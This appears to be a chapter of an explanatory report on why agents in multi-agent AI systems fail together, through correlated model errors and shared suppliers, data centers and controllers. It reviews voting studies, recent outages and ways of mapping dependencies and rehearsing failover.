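Adding agents reduces only the independent errors, so the majority's error rate never falls below 1%. With 21 agents, the common cause makes a wrong majority more than 7,000 times as likely. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each agent is equally accurate in both columns.

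### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* takes its name from an industrial standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. The system splits a job into small actions and has five agents perform each one. It then groups answers with similar meanings and picks one from the largest group. If the vote is close, it adds more agents, up to 13. The paper claims that this meets the Six Sigma standard on financial documents, customer support and contracts, using models that each get 5% of actions wrong.

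The evidence for this claim is weak. According to an appendix, the defect rates come from the binomial formula used in the voting calculation above, so they assume independence and can't be evidence for it. (They also don't quite match the formula, which gives about 1 defect per million for 13 agents.) Measuring such a low rate would take millions of actions with known correct results. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty for safety-critical programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

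The paper does consider correlated errors. The error correlation ρ is 0 if one agent's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if both always fail on the same tasks. The paper puts ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families and gives this bound on the system's error rate:

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p,

where P is the error rate of a vote among independent agents and p is that of a single agent. For 13 agents with p = 5%, the bound is about 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million. That would still be a large improvement on 5%, but it is more than a thousand times the claimed rate.

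*The Six Sigma Agent* nevertheless concludes, through an algebraic mistake, that 11 such agents could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. Solving the bound correctly gives a maximum correlation of only about 0.00005 for 13 agents, and 11 agents miss the standard even if their errors are fully independent. Adding agents when a vote is close doesn't help with shared mistakes either, because agents that all make the same mistake vote the same way, so the vote isn't close.

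### Independently written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Redundant hardware works well because parts usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy doesn't automatically work as well for software, where failures come from design faults. In N-version programming, several teams therefore write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each output.

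The classic test of this method is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

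The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If 27 versions each failed independently on one in 1,000 tests, the chance of exactly eight failing together at least once in a million tests would be about two in a trillion.

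The students hadn't copied each other's mistakes. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points even when they work alone. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused them the most trouble. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misrepresented their work.

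In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 initial tests. In the million main tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs failed together even when they came from different agent systems or were written in different languages. Many of the shared failures came from ambiguous or particularly difficult parts of the specification.

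Majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in the million tests, while the average group of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program.

### The effective number of agents

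Correlation can be expressed as a loss of agents. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The average error of N agents then has variance

(σ²/N²) × [N + N(N − 1)ρ] = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The N in the first bracket comes from the agents' own variances, and N(N − 1)ρ comes from the pairs. The average of M independent agents would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives

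M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

M, the effective number of agents, is the number of independent agents that would give an equally stable average. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 agents are worth | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured shared mistakes among ten agents that all ran on Llama 3.1 8B. In their prediction market, agents bet on which of two answers was correct, and the price of an answer rose as agents bought it. Each agent saw the current price and bet if its confidence in the answer was higher. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

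The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market's answer was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. This difference is within the margin of error, so the group was no better than one agent but not clearly worse. Using 5, 20 or 40 agents instead made no noticeable difference.

Agents make correlated errors even when they can't influence each other through the market price. When Begin and colleagues ran models separately, answers from the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68 across four model families, so ten answers were again worth about 1.4 independent ones. These errors therefore arise differently from those that agents pass on in messages. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of test may exaggerate the correlation, because models could have learned the same misconceptions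 from their training data.

Later training also made the models more alike. Preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favor the kinds of answers evaluators prefer, raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%. The same step can therefore improve each agent and make extra copies of it less useful.

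### Models from different developers

Using models from different families lowers the error correlation but doesn't remove it. In Begin and colleagues' tests, these models had an average error correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared far more models, using existing multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so agreement above chance doesn't prove that the models share anything, but shared errors affect a vote in the same way whatever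 their cause.

More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures. On the 71-model leaderboard, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. A network that replaces its models with better ones will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be shared by all its agents.

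The models also tended to agree on more open judgments. Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate job applications, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unqualified, so the 20% doesn't measure how often the models made the same mistake. But when one model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model may do so too.

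*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three older models from different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, so the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but when Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely, the average correlation was still 0.78.

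Spiro's measure partly reflects unpredictable outcomes. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 0.7, even if 30% was the best possible estimate. The same is true of human forecasters, whose errors Spiro says typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. That figure comes from earlier research in which people didn't answer these questions, so the gap between models and people is uncertain.

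### Why pairwise correlation understates joint failure

All these studies compare agents in pairs, which can make larger groups look safer than they are. In the earlier example where a tenth of errors had a common cause, any two agents have an error correlation of only 0.09. By the formula, a very large group of them is equivalent to 11 independent agents, which would produce a wrong majority 0.03% of the time. The true figure is 1%, more than 30 times as high. The estimate is too low because the effective number describes the typical spread of the group's average error, while the danger comes from rare tasks on which every agent fails.

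How often each pair of agents fails together doesn't determine how often all of them do. For example, suppose three agents answer 100 questions, each gets 10 wrong, and any two are both wrong on exactly 4. All three may miss the same 4 questions, or each pair may miss a different set of 4 that the third agent gets right.

| Number of questions | All three agents fail on the same 4 | Each pair shares a different 4 |
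|---|---|---|
| Each agent is wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Each pair is wrong together | 4 | 4 |
| All three are wrong | 4 | 0 |
| A majority is wrong | 4 | 12 |

The groups have identical pairwise correlations but need different safeguards. If each pair of agents fails together on a different set of questions and gives matching wrong answers, voting is worse than relying on one agent. But at least one agent is always right, so a reliable way to recognize the right answer would eliminate every error. If all three agents fail on the same 4 questions, voting works better, but no method of choosing among their answers can get those questions right.

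Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. He gave math problems from the MATH-500 benchmark to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Voting, or any other way of selecting one of the models' answers, could therefore have scored at most 94.8%.

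Chen then estimated the joint failure rate from the pairwise correlations, using the standard statistical method, which treats errors as the result of difficulty that varies smoothly from question to question. It predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, less than half the observed rate. The predictions were accurate for pairs but got steadily worse as he added models. If difficulty varies smoothly, a large enough group almost always includes a model that succeeds. If there are problems that no model can solve, adding models doesn't help with them.

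The 5.2% figure is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, giving a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also graded the answers automatically, and an earlier version of his grader had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The corrected version may still reject some right answers, since the best model's score of 83.6% seems low for a leading model on this benchmark. If so, a few of the 17 problems may not be joint failures.

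Models also failed together on other tasks that required them to write their own answers. All 18 models in one test failed on 5 of 63 difficult programming problems. On multiple-choice science questions, by contrast, 52 models never all failed on the same question. Chen then removed the answer options from some of these science questions and had a panel of models grade the written answers. Every model failed on 10 of 79 questions, compared with none with the options. When dozens of models choose from a few options, at least one will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. Agents that write code or plans rarely have a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they all fail together.

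### When diversity costs accuracy

The obvious remedy is to mix different models, but a weaker model can do more harm by being wrong than good by being different. Suppose one agent is wrong 5% of the time and two others are each wrong 25% of the time, all independently. The majority is wrong if both weaker agents are wrong, or if the strong agent and exactly one weaker agent are wrong:

0.25² + (2 × 0.25 × 0.75) × 0.05 = 8.1%.

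The group would do better to follow its strongest member, even though its errors are perfectly independent.

Chen found the same problem in real models. He formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, voting lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points on an easier set of questions and by 10 points on a harder one. The less similar models in a group were often less accurate, and they outvoted the strongest model.

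Mixing different models helped when they were about equally accurate. Chen compared three such models with three answers from the best single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, and the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average. In math, where the different models were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and might have been due to chance.

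Another approach is to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Perfect selection would have raised accuracy on the easier set from 92.3% to 96.7%, but Chen's best automatic selector achieved about 9% of the possible improvement, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the leading models disagreed, the questions were little help in predicting which one would be right.

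A weaker model of a different kind is useful as a backup after a crash because it works only when the stronger one is unavailable. If all the agents vote on every answer, however, the extra agents need to be nearly as accurate as the best one.

### Making agents fail differently

An operator with only one model can still vary how it uses that model. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert. This lowered the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy and raised the effective number of agents from about 1.6 to 2.1. Varying the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, lowered the correlation by a similar amount but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Mixing Llama with another model family lowered the correlation slightly more, to 0.40. Even then, the group lacked most of the protection that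 ten agents seem to offer.

Models trained on the same data may have the same weaknesses. In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold analyze this mathematically for programs that sort cases into two classes. Another training run on the same data may avoid an error caused by randomness in training, but every run may repeat an error caused by a gap in the data.

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but good qualifications. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of missing that group entirely. Ten models trained on a sample that omits the group may all reject its members, because nothing in the data shows that they are qualified. With a sample of 5,000 applicants, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Training each model on a separate sample also makes a shared gap less likely, but it requires collecting more data.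 Language models learn from far larger collections of text, but much of it comes from the same public sources, so models from different developers may still share many gaps.

Operators also need a way to tell which models are different, since models that word their answers differently can still make the same mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore uses separate measures for how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs. Directly testing for shared failures is the most reliable method, but it requires many tasks with known answers.

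Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a warning sign in ordinary writing. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much two models' texts had in common by compressing them. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the compressed size of texts x and y joined together. Their distance is

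[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 160 bytes together, their distance is (160 − 100)/120, or 0.5. Texts with more patterns in common have a smaller distance, because the compressor can reuse patterns from one text when it compresses the other. Tieman and Markou also compressed versions of the texts with their bytes shuffled, and subtracted the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could explain. The remaining distance reflects how the models arrange text, not just which characters they use.

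The researchers then compared these distances with the models' mistakes on ten other sets of tests. Pairs with more distant writing shared fewer mistakes, after they accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship had the same direction on all ten sets. Shared wrong answers beyond what chance would produce were about half as common among the most distant pairs as among the closest. Similarity of meaning showed almost no such trend.

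An operator could use this method to screen models without seeing their weights or training data. But the rank correlation was only −0.216, so writing distance predicts little about any particular pair. Tieman and Markou also haven't tested whether groups chosen this way make better decisions. Because the measure compares models in pairs, it can't show how often the whole group will fail.

### Checks of a different kind

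Agreement is weaker evidence when agents share causes of error. If five independent agents are each wrong 10% of the time, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 59,000 cases. If a tenth of their errors have a common cause, it is wrong about once in 62. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar tasks as a possible warning, and using checks that rely on different methods, such as human review and fixed rules.

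A language model that judges another model's answer may repeat its mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested judges that marked an answer as correct if it matched their own. These judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own developer.

Running a program or checking a calculation is more independent, because the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. In the common-cause example, a perfect check would reduce the error rate of five agents from 1.6% to 1.0%, since at least one agent is right in nearly all the other cases. When all five are wrong, the check can't supply the right answer, but it can reject their answers and alert someone. Real checks are less reliable, especially if the same model writes both a program and its tests.

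Human reviewers may have some of the same blind spots. Spiro compared forecasting errors across five subject areas and found that human forecasters' biases on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release closely resembled the models' biases. With only five areas, this could be a coincidence, but it would be expected if models learned their biases from human writing. People and models may also work from the same faulty information. If the chart that misled the forecasting agent had carried the wrong units, a careful person could have ordered too much as well.

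A simple rule can catch some mistakes that all the forecasters share. If the manufacturer normally orders about 10,000 units, software could hold any order above 20,000 for confirmation. It would hold the order for 105,000, whichever model had read the chart. It would still let through an order for 15,000 when the company needed 10,500, so the rule limits the damage from a shared mistake but doesn't correct the forecast.

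## Shared suppliers and shared control

Agents that share a supplier can all stop working at once, just as agents that share a model can all give the same wrong answer. The fifth premise of the argument for resilience therefore has to hold for availability too, which is the share of time an agent can do its job. Nine agents in separate programs don't fail independently if they all call one company's model, if their models run in one building, or if one organization can shut them all down.

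### Drawing a dependency map

A dependency map is a table of what each agent needs to keep working. Each row is an agent or a group of similar agents, and the columns name the model's provider, the cloud or data center where the agent runs, the network that carries its messages, and whoever has the power to stop it. For each name in the table, an analyst crosses out every agent that depends on it and checks whether the rest can still do the network's job. An agent that can use either of two data centers stays on the map until both are gone.

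Two suppliers may rely on the same third company. For example, two cloud companies may rent space in the same building, and a dependency map that lists only the companies named in the contracts can miss this.

Suppose nine agents run on three models, and two of the models run in the same data center.

| Agents | Model provider | Data center | Network | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Company A | X | Carrier P | Operator, company A, owner of X |
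| 4–6 | Company B | X | Carrier P | Operator, company B, owner of X |
| 7–9 | Company C | Y | Carrier Q | Operator, company C, owner of Y |

If the network needs a majority of its nine agents, it can survive losing any one model, which would leave six agents, but not data center X, which would leave only three. Losing carrier P would also leave it without a majority, and the table lists the same operator for every agent.

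Sharing a data center can greatly increase the risk that the network loses its majority. Suppose each model's software and each data center are independently down 1% of the time, ignoring carrier failures. With three models in separate data centers, each model is unavailable 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of the time, and the network lacks a majority only when at least two models are unavailable at once. If two models share a data center, a single failure there is enough to remove the majority.

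| What the network needs | Downtime with three data centers | Downtime if two models share one |
|---|---|---|
| At least five agents | 0.12%, or 10 hours a year | 1.05%, or 92 hours a year |
| At least one agent | 0.0008%, or 4 minutes a year | 0.02%, or 106 minutes a year |

Reassigning the agents doesn't solve the problem. If five agents ran on company C's model, the network would survive the loss of X, but it would fail whenever that model or data center Y was down, which is 1.99% of the time. When nine agents are split between two data centers, one always holds at least five, so a network that needs a majority must use a third data center to survive the loss of any one.

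### The outages of September 3, 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, run by three competing companies, had overlapping outages on the morning of September 3, 2026. The table combines the times and causes in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

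| Service | Disruption (Pacific Time) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 to 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | About 6:30 to 10:05 | An outage at its computing center in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 to 8:17, with more errors later | A routing error, for the first period |

All three services had problems between 7:43 and 8:17, but not all of their users lost access. Anthropic reported higher error rates on some of its models, and OpenAI's routing error affected only some users.

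Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, also had problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, the company blamed the simultaneous trouble at Grok and Claude. Having several providers helps only if a working one can take over the requests. The reports on OpenAI's outage list ChatGPT and Codex, but not the API that other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. Cursor might have kept more of its service running by moving requests to OpenAI, if its users would accept a different model.

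The three companies have not confirmed a common cause. The large cloud and network companies were suspected first, but ITPro found that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were operating normally.

The Memphis failure is a better candidate to explain part of the overlap. SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic rents computers in Memphis. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center there. According to xAI's announcement, the site had more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, which Anthropic planned to use to serve Claude's paying subscribers. By mid-June, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) listed the site as operating, with SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as the user.

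But Colossus 1 may not be the data center that failed. It is one of several that SpaceX runs, and *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble connecting it to the others. If Anthropic had all of Colossus 1's capacity, a fault confined to that site should have stopped Claude but not Grok. Either the failure was at another site, or it affected something several sites share, or Grok still used part of Colossus 1. SpaceX also rents computers to Google, so Anthropic isn't the only possible partner. Anthropic's use of a Memphis data center is well documented, but no one has confirmed that it used the equipment that failed.

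Even if the Memphis failure affected Claude, it would not explain ChatGPT's trouble, as Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември* points out. Some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, much like the cascades in Motter and Lai's model. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, and nobody has published traffic figures to support the overload theory.

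Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without clear explanations from providers, companies can't judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely an outage is to recur. Filling in the deeper columns of a dependency map requires information that suppliers may not disclose.

### How often AI services go down

Ookla, which owns the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted 51 days with major disruptions to AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 (Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla*, 2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Microsoft Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2, so most of the increase came from Claude.

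Ookla counted a day as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its normal daily number of user reports in the United States. This measures the number of complaints, and a short outage at a busy hour can draw more of them than a long one at night. Users may also blame an AI service for a fault in their own connection. If Ookla calculated the normal number over the whole period, a growing service would pass the threshold more easily in 2026 than in 2025, even if it was no less reliable. The figures are reasonable evidence that disruptions became more noticeable, but they can't provide the downtime percentages needed for a calculation like the one for nine agents.

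Counts of major disruption days help show how often bad days coincide by chance. If Claude has 39 such days in a 90-day quarter and ChatGPT has two, and their failures are independent, both would have one on the same day about 0.9 times a quarter (39 × 2/90). Two services having a bad day together is therefore weak evidence of a common cause. Three services failing within an hour and a half is much less likely by chance, though people notice the rare coincidences and overlook the many days without one.

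In November 2026, a bank, an airline and Microsoft's email service had outages within days of each other. Experts who spoke to Walker for *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) saw little connection between them. Downdetector received more US problem reports that week than in any other week of the previous year, but it recorded three major outages over 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

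### A cloud outage with a documented cause

OpenAI (2026) confirmed that routine network maintenance at an infrastructure provider caused its outage on July 23, 2026. The provider's maintenance system included more devices than intended, some of which carried traffic into and out of a region. It then removed network routes that this traffic needed. OpenAI's services could no longer reliably reach the other components they relied on, so requests failed or timed out.

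The disruption began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific Time, and engineers started moving traffic away from the region at about 8:49. Service had begun to recover by 11:16. The provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, then activated in additional regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic. The services didn't fully recover until about 2:26 p.m., after nearly seven hours.

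A mistake at one supplier disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API. Agents in the networks of otherwise unconnected companies would have had trouble at the same time. A second region would have helped during the first wave, but less during the second, because the provider's protection system operated across regions. A dependency map should therefore include the automatic systems that can block traffic, as well as the computers and cables.

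Physical causes such as war can also disrupt data centers in neighboring countries at the same time. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes drone strikes in March 2026 that cut power to Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Customers had to move their work to Amazon data centers elsewhere.

### Removal by decision

A supplier or a government can also take agents out of service while all the equipment works. SpaceX leases computers to Anthropic, and according to Capacity, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim them if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". SpaceX also competes with Anthropic through Grok, and it completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock In Focus* reports. SpaceX would appear on a map of Cursor's dependencies as a model provider, a data-center owner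 and the governing body.

A government can bar a whole class of users from using a provider. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from military contracts after they failed to agree on permitted uses of its models. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, and the cases were still pending in May. Such a decision would remove all the agents in a military network built on Claude at the same time, even if they ran in many data centers.

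Engineers can restart a failed server, but a ban on a provider's agents may last until a court or a negotiation ends it. Spare agents from the same provider don't help, because the ban covers them too. Even using several providers may not be enough if they all answer to one government. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are all American companies, so a network that uses all three is still exposed to one country's orders.

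A ban may at least come with notice, which would let an operator test a replacement before the ban takes effect. It may also be justified, because a network that no authority can interrupt will keep running when its agents do harm.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

The Covenant-72B training run depended on Bittensor for open membership and payments. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the run, left Bittensor, claiming that Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, had too much control over it. BTC-ECHO, a German cryptocurrency news site, reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theater" and accused Steeves of exercising far more control than the project's public image suggests.

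The dispute concerned Covenant's subnets, sections of Bittensor that each reward a particular kind of work. Covenant alleged that Steeves had

- suspended emissions (payments of newly created tokens) to its subnets,
- taken away its moderation rights,
- downgraded its infrastructure without its agreement, and
- put economic pressure on it by visibly selling tokens during the conflict.

BTC-ECHO stressed that nobody had independently confirmed these claims. If they are true, a few participants controlled payment on Bittensor even though many supplied its computation. Suspending emissions would gradually have much the same effect as switching off the machines, because contributors who earn nothing have little reason to keep paying for electricity and hardware.

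The price of TAO, Bittensor's token, fell by about 18% when Covenant announced its exit. This drop doesn't show how much function the network lost, because traders may sell when they expect trouble, even if every machine continues to work. Measuring the loss of function would require comparing how many contributors submitted work before and after the exit, and checking whether validators still scored it and whether the subnets still produced usable models. BTC-ECHO reports the price but none of this data. It judges that another subnet could replace one of Covenant's, and that lost trust would be harder to restore.

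A falling token price can still reduce the network's function later. Suppose a contributor earns tokens worth $100 a day and spends $90 on hardware and electricity. If the price drops by 18%, the tokens are worth $82 and the contributor loses $8 a day. Contributors with high costs would leave first, all because of the same price drop. A network that pays its members in one currency therefore has another common cause of departures, and its dependency map should include the currency.

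After the exit, people close to Steeves announced that Bittensor would develop a new model of subnet ownership in which owners lock up tokens for a time. This would tie control of a subnet more closely to a financial commitment. But it would not confirm Covenant's allegations or, by itself, limit the power of someone who can suspend payments.

### Fallback models

An operator can set up each agent to switch to a second provider's model when its usual model is unavailable. Dai recommends this to companies that rely on AI. The two models should have as few entries in common as possible on the dependency map. In the example of nine agents, company B's model would be a poor backup for company A's because both run in data center X.

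Even before an outage, the operator has to pay for access to the second model, adapt the agents' instructions to it and keep testing them as both models change. Another company also gets to see the agents' data, which some customers or laws may forbid.

A fallback can also fail because everyone switches to it at once, just as a busy team of agents can't absorb many departures. If three providers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other two would have to run at 105% to take on its work. An operator can reserve capacity in advance, but then pays for computers that are mostly idle.

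Software that switches or retries too readily makes this worse. After an outage on February 3, 2026, OpenAI (2026) found that repeated requests had overloaded other parts of its system and slowed recovery in one region. If every failed request leads to three more attempts, a service that is failing completely receives four times its normal traffic. Agents should wait longer after each failure and give up after a few attempts, although some will then stay idle for a while after the service has recovered.

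### Local open-weight models

After the September outages, commentators also suggested keeping a smaller open-weight model on local computers. Anyone can download such a model and run it without its developer's help, so it keeps working when a cloud provider fails or closes an account. The operator still needs power and working hardware, and must obey any law that forbids using the model.

The backup may be less capable, which matters more in some roles than in others. In Lu and colleagues' replacement tests, switching to an open model usually made little difference, except for the coding agent. An operator could use a local model for routine messages and hold difficult programming tasks until the main model returns.

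Local hardware is expensive, and if the nine-agent network bought computers only to cover its 92 hours of downtime a year, they would be idle 99% of the time. Moving one model to a third data center would prevent about 82 of those hours, perhaps for less money. However, it would not protect the network from a decision by the model's provider, and that protection is the strongest reason to keep a local copy.

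### Rehearsed failover

Failover, which switches work from a failed component to a spare, often fails when its first use is in an emergency. Haranas describes a power failure at a Google data center in London in October 2026, after an underground cable fault cut the main supply. The resulting outage lasted about six hours, and Google traced it partly to a control system that couldn't respond properly because of an earlier misconfiguration.

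Spare capacity can also look sufficient until it has to carry the full load. In another incident, OpenAI lost one regional copy of a database during cloud maintenance. The region's remaining capacity couldn't handle all the requests, and many slowed down or failed. A rehearsal during light traffic might not have revealed this problem, since the remaining copies could have handled the load.

After the July 23 outage, OpenAI planned to run critical services in more regions, detect network trouble faster and test recovery from losing a region more often. Such tests take engineers' time and carry some risk, because realistic ones interrupt working components. For a small network of agents, the equivalent test is to block one provider for an hour during normal work and see which tasks stop.

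During an outage, an agent typically receives no reply or a server error, and trying again later makes sense. If a provider decides to close the account, the agent's requests are refused immediately, and retrying won't help. Software written only for outages might keep retrying anyway, so the operator should also test what happens when the agents' access keys stop working. The agents' instructions and unfinished work need to be stored somewhere accessible without those keys.
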